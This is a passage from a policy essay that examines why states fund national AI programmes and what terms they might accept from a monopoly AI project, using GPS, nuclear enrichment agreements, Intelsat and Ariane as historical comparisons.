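The story is doubtful as it stands. The open GPS signal is available without a request, and accounts of the fighting describe Indian pilots timing their bombing runs with hand-held GPS receivers, which were subject to selective availability like everyone else's. India could have asked for the encrypted signal or more precise data, and a refusal of either is quite plausible, since India was not an American ally and had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. But neither government seems to have published a record of such a request. India also waited seven years before approving its own system, so the episode is better evidence of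 how Indians explain NavIC than of what caused it.

India also kept using GPS. It worked with the American company Raytheon to build GAGAN, a system costing about ₹774 crore that corrects GPS signals to guide aircraft. Several of NavIC's imported atomic clocks failed, and a replacement satellite launched in January 2025 did not reach its planned orbit. By mid-2025 only four NavIC satellites were providing navigation, the minimum needed to work out a position. Few Indians would notice if NavIC stopped working, though military planners might.

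Russia and China also have global systems, Japan has a regional one, and South Korea plans to spend 3.7 trillion won (about $2.8 billion) on its own by 2035. Counting all the EU's members, 33 of the UN's 193 states have or are building a system. The other 160 or so have not built one, though many could not have afforded to, and their ships, banks and phones rely on foreign armed forces or the EU for position and time.

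Many states are content to rely on GPS without controlling it, perhaps partly because the United States can't cut off a single customer. It could jam the signal in one region, but it could hardly turn off the open signal everywhere without disrupting its own economy. An AI provider, by contrast, knows who its customers are and can close one account without affecting the rest. Phones can also use four satellite navigation systems at once for almost no extra money, whereas if one AI project had a monopoly, states would have no alternative. So the fact that many states are content with GPS is weak evidence that they would be content with a monopoly's AI.

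### Why uranium enrichment gives a state the option of a weapon

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, which separates the slightly lighter atoms from the rest. The same machines can produce fuel or weapons material.

Turning reactor fuel into weapons-grade uranium takes less work than the percentages suggest. Engineers give a kilogram of uranium with a fraction *x* of uranium-235 the value *V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))*, and measure the work of enrichment as the total value of the product and waste minus that of the starting material. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units of work from natural uranium, 56 from 5% reactor fuel, and 18 from 20% uranium.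 A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore done just over 70% of the work needed for 90% uranium, and one that enriches to 20% has done about nine-tenths of it.

A state that buys its fuel has enriched uranium but not the machines to enrich it further, so it can't bring the uranium to weapons grade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but allows them to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection, though few do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a think tank's count of 14 countries that enrich uranium, nine of them with nuclear weapons. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, so most of them buy enriched fuel from someone else, which makes output-only sharing normal in this industry.

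### What the UAE gave up and received

The UAE went further and made a legal promise not to enrich uranium. Its government had announced in 2008 that it would rely on the international fuel market. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) contains the text that made this policy binding and a covering message in which President Obama calls it the first such obligation in an agreement of this type. The UAE also gave up reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the UAE breaks its promise, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

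In return, American companies could sell the UAE reactors, parts, fuel and technology for 30 years. The US government also promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. This is weaker than a guarantee, but the UAE could buy from several countries and keep a stock, so it did not need to rely on the promise alone.

The UAE got the power stations it wanted. South Korean companies built four reactors at Barakah, using some technology of American origin, and the last began commercial operation in 2024. According to The National, the plant would provide up to a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE agreed to forgo uranium enrichment, but it had no enrichment industry, and one would probably have produced fuel at above the market price.

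The UAE also protected itself against being the only country to make the sacrifice. The United States promised it terms "no less favorable" than those given to any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons in an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it is not automatically entitled to the same terms.

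Emirati officials care about this comparison. After the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching, Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, had told him that the country no longer felt bound by its commitment not to enrich. Royce told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CBS News, that Al Otaiba had argued America's friends would want a right that their worst enemy had won. The clause did not cover the Iran deal, because the deal was not an American cooperation agreement. In May 2016 Al Otaiba said publicly that the UAE did not plan to change its position, according to the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact*. The UAE has not enriched uranium since.

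### Saudi Arabia's refusal

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and would not accept the same terms. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, blames the delay on the kingdom's refusal to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets international inspectors visit sites a state has not declared. In 2023 the Saudi energy minister said the kingdom planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export.

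The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two governments signed an agreement in July 2026.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Legal promise not to enrich | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Limit | None allowed | 5% at first, and up to 20% after a further study |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol in force before any American nuclear exports | Extra inspections only at sites of joint work with the US |
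| Reactors | Four at Barakah, built by South Korean companies | American-designed AP1000s planned |

The agreement is not yet in force. As of early December 2026, senators expected to vote within days on a resolution to block it, but the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The agreement was expected to take effect later that month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January and may add restrictions. President Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition.

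Even under these terms, the United States would not share its centrifuge designs. One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil. Saudi Arabia would then have enrichment much as Abu Dhabi will have OpenAI's models, with the machines inside its borders but under someone else's control. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, warns that Saudi Arabia could spy on such a plant or seize it, and that a future US president might have to destroy it.

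If the joint study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich uranium alone or with another partner, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). This provision may be in one of two side letters that the administration has not published.

Saudi Arabia's long holdout makes more sense as an effort to keep the option of building a bomb than as an effort to save money on fuel. A report by two international nuclear agencies found that known Saudi uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, and the kingdom could buy fuel on the same market as the UAE. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. A state that wants that option needs centrifuges, however reliable and cheap its fuel supply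 is.

By refusing, Saudi Arabia got better terms than the UAE got by accepting, but the refusal delayed its nuclear power. The UAE has had nuclear power since 2020, while Saudi Arabia still has none. In July, *טראמפ בצרות* (הכהן and נכטיגל, 2026), an article on an Israeli news site, reported that Abu Dhabi had invoked a clause in its agreement to demand the same terms as Saudi Arabia. The article seems to rely on a New York Times report, and the UAE does not appear to have confirmed the demand. If the report is right, the UAE, the model case of a state accepting output without capability, accepted its terms for 17 years, until a neighbour was offered more.

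Nuclear fuel differs from AI in ways that made it easier for the UAE to forgo enrichment. A country can store several years' supply of fuel, which would give it time to find another seller if it were cut off, but it can't store future answers from a model it doesn't hold. Fuel also has one civilian use, and the Emirati economy loses almost nothing by leaving enrichment to others. A state that gave up training advanced AI would give up part of many industries and a military capability.

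Owning a share of the supplier is not much of a safeguard either. In the 1970s Iran took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution the two governments disputed the loan and the fuel contracts. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium, and Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

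### Intelsat's votes

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", offered more than Eurodif or GPS did, because its members had votes. In 1964 the United States was the only Western country that could put communications satellites into orbit. According to a *lit review of some international organisations*, the United States could have built a global system alone, but gave up some control to gain the prestige of an international organisation.

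Each Intelsat member's votes matched its investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, managed the system and began with 61% of the votes. Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the other 8.5%. On important matters, Comsat needed the support of members with at least another 12.5%. Western Europe could therefore block these decisions by voting together, because the other three countries had only 8.5%.

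These terms were temporary, and members renegotiated them between 1969 and 1971. From 1973, each member's votes were based on its use of the system, up to a limit of 40%. The American share later fell to about a quarter. MacAskill would give the United States 52% of a monopoly project, which is close to its position in Intelsat's early years, but Intelsat's members had a promise of renegotiation.

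Intelsat served every inhabited continent by 1969, and more than 100 states eventually joined. Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project can build a strategically important technology and leave both the United States and its allies better off than if the US had acted alone. That is fair for the satellites, but members had much less influence over the rockets that launched them.

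### Symphonie and Ariane

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie. They planned to launch the satellites on Europa, a rocket that several European governments were developing together. Europa failed repeatedly, and after another failure in November 1971 the two governments had to ask for an American rocket.

Since 1965, American policy had been to withhold help from communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. The United States agreed to launch the Symphonie satellites only if France and West Germany used them for experiments and not for a commercial service. It launched them in December 1974 and August 1975, and both worked. But under these terms, Europe could not sell satellite communications, however good its satellites were, unless the United States, its competitor, agreed to launch them.

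In July 1973, after the United States had set its conditions for launching Symphonie but before the first launch, European ministers approved Ariane, a new rocket that would cost a little over 2 billion francs (about $450 million). France took on more than 60% of the cost and most of the risk of overruns, while West Germany cared more about Spacelab, a laboratory for the American space shuttle. Both countries had faced the same terms for Symphonie, but the French government concluded that Europe needed its own launcher, while the German government was more willing to keep working with NASA.

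Symphonie probably did more to save Europe's effort to build its own rocket than to start it, though French officials often present the satellite as the reason for Ariane. European governments had agreed to develop the Europa rocket in 1962, well before anyone asked for a Symphonie launch. After a decade of failures, there was a strong case for giving up and buying American rockets, and the American terms for launching Symphonie gave the French an argument against doing so. France also wanted the industry and the prestige, and its work on ballistic missiles had given it engineers who could build the rocket.

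Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the mid-1980s it had about half the commercial launch market. It also launched satellites for Intelsat, which France and West Germany never left.

The United States shared control of Intelsat because it needed foreign telephone authorities to connect American satellites to their networks, and they could have refused. Even the poorest member had a network that the United States needed for calls to that country. A monopoly AI project would need the few states that supply the chip industry, and MacAskill's proposal makes several of them founders. It would need very little from most other states, so they would probably get worse terms than Intelsat's members did.

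### Who accepted and who refused

A state needed enough money to build its own alternative to GPS, but wealth did not determine which states built one. Britain, Canada and Australia could all have paid for a regional navigation system but didn't build one, while India did when it was much poorer than any of them.

The governments that refused could all imagine a serious conflict in which the provider would not be on their side. India fought Pakistan in 1999 without an American alliance. The EU wanted to be able to run a military operation that Washington did not support. Saudi Arabia doubts that anyone else would deter a nuclear-armed Iran on its behalf. Britain, by contrast, expects to fight alongside the United States, and the UAE hosts American forces. Access to better output doesn't seem to have been enough, since France could use the encrypted GPS signal as a NATO ally and still wanted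 Galileo.

Commercial rivalry with the provider had much the same effect in the case of Ariane. A state that wants to sell satellites can't accept launch terms set by its competitor, though it could accept a foreign satellite system if it only wanted to make telephone calls. France and the EU are in a similar position because they have Mistral, but most of the roughly 125 countries with no AI program are not.

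The states that refused these offers kept using the foreign output. Europeans and Indians navigate by GPS, France and West Germany stayed in Intelsat, and Saudi Arabia plans to buy American reactors. Refusal meant paying for a second source, as it has for most of the governments now funding their own AI.

They could do this because neither GPS nor Intelsat banned users from building an alternative. The EU could build Galileo and keep using GPS. Intelsat's members had to consult the organisation before setting up a competing international system, but they could still set one up. Only the nuclear offer made the output conditional on giving up the capability. Of the two Gulf states that received that offer, one accepted and the other held out until Washington withdrew the condition. MacAskill's limit on training and his ban on selling frontier chips to non-members make his plan much more like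 the nuclear offer than like Intelsat.

Governments that chose not to rely on these offers also took years to build their own systems. Galileo needed almost 18 years from proposal to first service, NavIC about ten from approval to its seventh satellite, and Ariane more than six from approval to first flight. Those delays did little harm, because GPS signals and American rockets did not become much more powerful in the meantime. Developers now replace leading AI models within months. A state that waited to see how a monopoly project treated it before starting its own program might never catch up, which gives governments that doubt the project a reason to keep building now.

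## What the spending shows and what else explains it

India, France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could all buy leading American models when they started their programs, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain why they built their own. The table lists the answers to the four questions from the first section.

| | India | France | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What foreign access was available? | Leading models at ordinary prices, later free subscriptions | Leading models at ordinary prices | Leading models; advanced chips needed a US licence, and for many buyers still do | Leading models; advanced chips need a US licence |
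| What did the state pay for? | About $210 million by March 2027, mainly to help build Indian models | Use of Mistral's models, a shareholding, a share of a loan | Falcon and K2, data centres, stakes in foreign companies | Data centres, a $3 billion stake in xAI, ALLaM |
| What stays imported, and who can stop it? | Chips; Washington | Chips; Washington | Chips and the operators of Stargate UAE; Washington | Chips and Grok; Washington or xAI |
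| Does it still use foreign AI? | Yes, mostly through companies | Companies do; the state bars officials from ChatGPT | Yes, and it is buying more | Yes, with Grok planned for the whole country |

The last two rows are much the same for all four countries. The US government could delay the next chip delivery to any of them, and companies in all four still use American AI. The countries differ most in what they paid for. India has paid mainly for models, France for the use of a private company's models, and the Gulf states for data centres and shares in foreign companies. Yet the Gulf states have the strongest legal control over their models, because state institutions and a state-owned company hold the weights of Falcon, K2 and ALLaM. India and France rely on their power to regulate Sarvam and Mistral, which are private companies.

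The sums are hard to compare. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the UAE has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. That is about 700 times what India's mission will have used by March 2027, but very little of it can have gone into Falcon and K2. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters like K2-V2, took about 6 million hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. At $3 an hour, that would cost $18 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that, but ten such models would still cost a tiny fraction of $148 billion.

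The programs also overlap. In February 2026 G42, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to set up one of India's most powerful AI computers, with Emirati money. Joshi presents the deal as a middle way between independence and dependence, because the machine will be in India and subject to Indian data rules. But G42 is reportedly building a network of centres that it will own and operate for other governments, starting with India. If this computer is part of that network, India will need the goodwill of Abu Dhabi as well as Washington to keep using it.

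### Industry and jobs

A government that mainly wants a new industry will look for sales, jobs and exports, and will stop funding a business that never makes money. It has no reason to keep foreign models out of its data centres, since the companies running them pay rent like any other tenant. A government that wants AI capability will keep funding a model that loses money, and will turn down a good foreign offer for the company that owns it.

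Saudi Arabia fits the first description. Humain has rented out nearly all of its first cluster, invests in companies to win them as tenants, and plans to sell shares. The UAE comes close, since Abu Dhabi is reportedly considering selling most of G42. Joshi writes that a key Emirati motive is to find new income as oil and gas revenue declines.

France's motive is harder to classify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is mainly technological sovereignty, meaning control of sensitive data and infrastructure and less reliance on foreign technology. But the example it takes from President Macron is as much about trade, and could apply to cars as well as AI. In November 2025 he asked for a European preference in public purchasing, complaining that China buys Chinese products and the United States prefers American ones, while the EU in practice prefers foreign ones.

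Official statements rarely separate the two motives. When India's Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a chip industry program, in July 2026, the government said it would support growth, strengthen national security and bring technological leadership, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

### Languages and values

A government that only wants good AI in its own languages should use whichever model handles them best, whoever owns it. It could also adapt a foreign open-weight model, which costs single-digit millions of dollars according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). It should lose interest in a domestic model once foreign ones are good enough.

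National models have not always outperformed foreign ones in their own languages. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 88% of the Korean questions correctly, and HyperClovaX, from Korea's Naver, answered 72%. A Thai model trailed GPT-4o in Thai by 27 percentage points. In French, GPT-4o scored 98% and Mistral's model 95%. Only the Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2, beat GPT-4o in its own language, by 85% to 82%. The Thai model was very small, with 8 billion parameters, so the test is better evidence of how countries' existing models performed than of what a well-funded national model could do.

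Foreign models have improved since. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested four newer closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that they answered most questions about local culture better in the local language than in English. Models from the region gained even more from using the local language. This suggests that local developers add something, although a larger gain does not mean a higher score.

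Language explains little of France's spending, since American models handle French very well. It explains more of India's, because India has many languages, and they cost more to process with foreign models. Exam questions don't measure that cost, or how natural a chatbot sounds to a farmer in Bihar.

A separate motive is control over the content of a model's answers. Lu and colleagues point out that a model's owner decides how it treats subjects like history and national identity. This motive fits Saudi Arabia's ALLaM best, though the kingdom also plans to use Grok, which suggests the motive has limits.

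### Secrets and defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state that controls a network can cut off its users or monitor what they send. Data protection addresses the monitoring. A ministry worried only about monitoring could run a foreign model in a cloud it trusts.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make American companies hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House describes growing concern about the law even among US allies. A ministry could avoid that risk by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines. France licensed Mistral's models instead, so secrecy alone doesn't explain its choice.

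In November 2025 France and Germany also agreed with Mistral and the German software company SAP to develop AI for public administration. The systems will run in European data centres, overseen by a board of European nationals, which gives some protection against both monitoring and a cut-off. The UAE, by contrast, let American officials monitor G42's clusters in return for chips, so keeping secrets from Washington can't have been its first priority.

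Defence is better seen as a limited demand for capability than as a rival explanation. An army needs models that work without an internet connection during a war, including a war that the supplier's government opposes. If that is all a state wants, it will control the models in a few sensitive fields and buy foreign AI for everything else. India seems to be heading this way. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier ones. France has gone further by giving a French assistant to civil servants as well as soldiers.

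Security can also be a reason to import AI. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries has an unacceptable security deficit. A British and American government test from July 2026, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, provides some evidence for this in cybersecurity. Models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. An agency that defended a network with Kimi K3 would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with one of those models. The difference would matter much less for work like sorting security alerts or deciding which flaws to fix first.

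### Prestige and bargaining

A government that wants prestige will focus more on launches than on whether anyone uses the product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an argument that the phrase "sovereign AI" lets governments signal a commitment to technology. Rankings serve the same purpose. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* mentions India's third place in a Stanford ranking alongside counts of the country's models and chips. An index that Chatham House uses ranks India tenth, well behind France.

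Prestige is a good explanation for the large gaps between announcements and spending, such as the one for Humain's 600,000 chips. It doesn't explain the French armed forces' agreement with Mistral well, because the ministry has kept the agreement's value secret. It also wouldn't explain giving civil servants a million accounts for an AI assistant that few voters will ever see.

Low use of a domestic model doesn't prove that it is a prestige project either, because even a government model with a serious purpose has to compete for users with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three American companies have 88% of the market for business access to models, by one estimate that Lu and colleagues cite.

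A state might also build its own AI to get better terms from a foreign supplier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, suggests that domestic AI could deter a supplier from cutting a country off. It lists other sources of leverage, including critical minerals, cheap energy and a large market, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage as a threat only once before suppliers find a way around it. The UAE has the most leverage of the four, since it hosts American computers and owns shares in American companies. Joshi describes its investments as geopolitical insurance.

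If a state ran its own AI program only to bargain, it would cut the program after getting a good deal. The UAE and Washington agreed on a 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, and MBZUAI trained K2-V2 from scratch afterwards. This isn't strong evidence, because one more model costs so little, but it suggests the UAE wanted something the deal had not given it.

### When a fallback is worth buying

A government can have most of these motives at once, so its budget can't prove which one led to the spending. A simple model can still show how much distrust of foreign suppliers the spending implies.

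Suppose that access to a foreign frontier model is worth *F* a year to a state. Each year there is a chance *p* that access is cut off, for simplicity for the whole year. A state with no fallback then loses *D*, because the services it built around the model stop working. A fallback costs *C* every year, and during a cut-off it prevents the loss of *D* and provides a benefit *O*, which is smaller than *F*.

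- Access alone is worth *(1 − p)F − pD*.
- Access with a fallback is worth *(1 − p)F + pO − C*.

The state should buy the fallback if *p(O + D)* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a cut-off. With *O* = 20, *D* = 30 and *C* = 4, *p* must be above 4/50, or 8%.

*F* has dropped out of the comparison because the fallback is useful only when the foreign model is gone. The foreign model's quality and price therefore don't matter, except that people may come to depend more on a better or cheaper one. This fits India's behavior, since it kept funding its own models while American companies were giving theirs away.

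Even mild distrust would justify India's spending. The mission will have cost an average of about $70 million a year. If its only purpose were to provide a fallback, and the government put the chance of a cut-off at 8%, the fallback would need to reduce the losses from a year without foreign AI by about $900 million to break even, or around 0.02% of India's yearly output.

A state may buy a fallback and still prefer access. Suppose that *F* is 100 and the supplier offers access only to states that give up their own models. A state that refuses has only its fallback, worth 20 − 4 = 16 a year. Accepting is worth *100(1 − p) − 30p*, where *p* is the chance of a cut-off, so refusing is better only if *p* is above 65%. A state that put the chance at 20% would pay for a fallback, but would give it up if it had to choose. If a cut-off did ten times as much damage (*D* = 300), the threshold would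 fall to 21%, and the same state would be close to refusing. Whether a state would refuse depends on *D*, and the spending is very weak evidence of the size of *D*.

The June cut-off was also short, lasting 19 days, or about a twentieth of a year. If the benefit of a fallback shrinks in proportion to the length of the cut-off, a state would need to expect three such cut-offs every two years for this fallback to pay for itself. This may help explain why governments spent so little in response.

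The model also overstates the value of training a national model, because a state can get a fallback without training one. Suppose that running a downloaded open-weight model costs 1 a year instead of 4, prevents the same loss, and provides a benefit of 18 during a cut-off instead of 20. Training a national model then costs 3 more each year and adds a benefit of 2 only in years with a cut-off, so it isn't worthwhile even if a cut-off is certain. A state that trains its own model must therefore want something else from it, such as support for its language, an industry or engineers who can build the next one, or it must doubt that it can keep getting good open-weight models.

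States have reason to doubt that open weights will stay available to download. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep copies of the weights they may need, along with the computers to run them, instead of relying on downloading them later.

A fallback can also be worth having even if nobody ever uses it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that threatens to withhold something others need. The most it can demand from a state is the difference between what the state has with access and what it has without. With the same numbers, that is 100 − (−30) = 130 for a state with no fallback and 100 − 20 = 80 for a state with one. If the dominant country demanded only a tenth of the maximum, the fallback would save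 the state 5 a year and cost 4.

Clayton and colleagues find that a small alternative can take away much of the dominant country's power. If a buyer can switch between suppliers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing a supplier with 95% of the market makes the service about 4.5 times as expensive, compared with about 2.6 times for a supplier with 85%. (An elasticity of 3 means that a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price shifts relative purchases by 3%.) They measured this kind of power in finance and manufacturing, and AI may be different, especially if no alternative can do what the best model does. But their result gives governments a reason to fund modest alternatives without trying to replace the main supplier.

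### What an attempt at the frontier would cost

A state that wanted its own model in place of foreign access would need one about as good. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order, estimates that this would cost a group of democracies starting now about $500 billion over four years. Leicht works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
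|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including large payments to attract researchers from American companies | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid connections | 13 |
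| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that the figures may be far off and claims only that their order of magnitude is right. The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, more than the whole campus planned for Abu Dhabi.

India's mission will cost about a quarter of 1% of this if it spends its full budget. The €655 million that France announced in June is even less. Mistral's record funding round would pay for about ten days of Leicht's project. The $830 million that seven banks lent for Mistral's data centre near Paris would pay for two or three more (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Only the UAE's $148 billion is on a similar scale, at about half of Leicht's yearly rate, but most of it went into data centres and foreign investments.

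These comparisons depend on which cost estimate is used. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single frontier model to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips to cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Saudi Arabia's stake in xAI cost about as much as one such model. The lowest published figures are much smaller, such as $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3, but Lu and colleagues note that these often cover only the final training run. Leicht's estimate is much higher because it covers four years of experiments and staff, as well as AI agents that speed up the research. A state could probably build one good model for a few billion dollars, but would need to spend far more to keep up with companies that replace theirs every few months. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* reports that the five largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in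 2026 alone.

The four governments' spending fits a fallback much better than a frontier model, which they are clearly not paying for. Leicht thinks a fallback is a mistake because a model some months behind is no help if Washington keeps the best models to itself and they decide wars and markets. If Washington lets other countries use the best models, importing them is cheaper than building a fallback.

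In terms of the simple model, Leicht claims that a fallback prevents very little of the damage. If it saved the state 5 instead of 30 and had no other benefit, it would be worth buying only when the chance of a cut-off was above 80%. Leicht may be right about cyber defence or weapons research, but the claim is too pessimistic for tax offices and hospitals, which mainly need the service to keep running. Leicht accepts that weaker models are useful for work that doesn't need frontier AI. According to the Stanford memo, it is often unresolved which uses need the best AI. A government that hasn't settled this can't know how good a fallback it needs.

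### Small budgets and weak demand

A small budget may show only that a country is poor. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) models a state that divides its money between data, computing, models and local norms, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. The state stops spending on an item when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere in the budget. In the simplest case it spends *(1/a) ln(k/μ)*, where *k* combines how much the state wants control with how effective its spending is, *a* measures how quickly the returns fall, and *μ* measures how scarce public money is. If two states want control equally but money is twice as scarce in one of them, that state spends about *0.7/a* less and may spend nothing.

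India could not afford Leicht's project, which would cost $125 billion a year, or about 3% of India's GDP. But poverty doesn't explain why its AI mission is so small. A month after the cut-off, the Cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (about $15 billion) for the Semicon 2.0 chip program, twelve times the AI mission's budget. India evidently finds large sums for technology it considers strategic, and it put them into chips. The AI mission also left much of its existing budget unspent, so a larger budget would not by itself have produced better models.

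For France, $125 billion a year would be close to 4% of national output, roughly twice what it spends on its armed forces. No government would pay that to insure against a cut-off it thinks fairly unlikely. Leicht agrees that no single middle power could manage it.

Singh and Sengupta treat the Gulf states as less short of money than India, so Gulf spending is a better test than India's. Chips and experienced engineers have been scarce there, and both take time to acquire even with money. Still, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had billions to invest in American AI companies, and neither has paid for a larger model of its own.

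A group of rich states could afford the attempt. Leicht's first choice of members is the EU, Canada and Australia, for which $125 billion a year would be about half of 1% of their combined output. The EU, however, plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have about a sixth of the chips that Leicht thinks necessary, and fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to one American cluster, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Lack of money does little to explain this gap. The governments would have to agree on where to build the data centres, who would lead the project and what to do if Washington offered one member a better deal, and most treasuries still regard the idea as a speculative technical bet.

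## What terms states might accept from a monopoly project

Suppose a monopoly project offered India, France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia metered access to its models at a fair price, on condition that they never train a frontier model themselves. None of them has such a model now, so they would give up very little immediately. But they would lose the option to train one later, and they would depend on a single supplier, which is riskier than depending on several.

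### One supplier instead of several

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht divides the risks of importing AI into three levels. The exporter may raise its prices or offer a worse version, as a software company might. It may ration supply to push up the price or because it wants the computing power for something else. Or it may cut the buyer off completely.

The main protection Leicht proposes against the first two risks is to buy from several suppliers with computers in several countries, which would be impossible under a monopoly. A full cut-off is a last resort today because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. A monopoly project would risk less by cutting off a customer, since its customers could not go elsewhere.

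A cut-off would also do more damage under a monopoly, because customers would have no rival to switch to. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had other models to turn to. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and American export controls can't reach them. Under a monopoly, governments could still run open-weight models, but developers would have to stop at the training limit, so the best downloadable model would fall further behind the project's models that hospitals and ministries had built their services around.

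The terms states would accept depend heavily on China. If China joined the project, or gave up frontier training to stay in good standing, its open-weight models would stop keeping pace with the frontier. If China refused, the project would not have a monopoly, and other states could still turn to China for AI.

The fallback model from the previous section shows roughly how much a monopoly changes the choice. As before, access is worth 100 a year, and a fallback costs 4 a year, prevents the damage from a cut-off and provides a benefit of 20 while the cut-off lasts. The chance of a cut-off is 10% a year. The damage to a state with no fallback, *D*, was 30, but under a monopoly it might be 80.

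| What the state has | Yearly worth if *D* = 30 | Yearly worth if *D* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and a fallback | 88 | 88 |
| Access only | 87 | 82 |
| A fallback only | 16 | 16 |

The fallback is worth 1 unit a year at *D* = 30 and 6 units a year at *D* = 80, so a state that gives it up at *D* = 80 needs at least 6 units a year in return to be as well off as before. The numbers are invented, but the fallback would be worth more under any numbers if a cut-off did more damage.

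The state might still accept without any compensation, even if it thought the terms unfair. If the project makes access conditional on giving up the fallback, the choice is between 82 and 16, and the state would refuse only if it put the chance of a cut-off above 47%. If better models made access worth 200, that threshold would rise to 66%.

Six units is also a minimum, because a state without a fallback is easier to pressure. Under Clayton and colleagues' method, the most the project could demand from a state without a fallback would rise from 130 to 180 a year, compared with 80 from a state with one.

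### Whether a training ban leaves room for a fallback

A ban that covered only frontier training would leave states room for a fallback at first. MacAskill's plan sets the limit at 10^27 operations. If Mistral had used all 3,800 of its chips for three months to train Large 4, at the efficiency assumed earlier, it would have used about 3 × 10^25 operations, or 3% of the limit. India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could also go on training models like their present ones. Such a state would have both access and a fallback, and the training limit would barely restrict it.

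The room left for national models would probably shrink. Forethought's draft treaty lets the project change the limit on training compute as training methods become more efficient. Because the limit is a rough way of capping what a model can do, the project would have good reason to lower it as efficiency improved. National models would then stay at roughly the same ability, while the project paid for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

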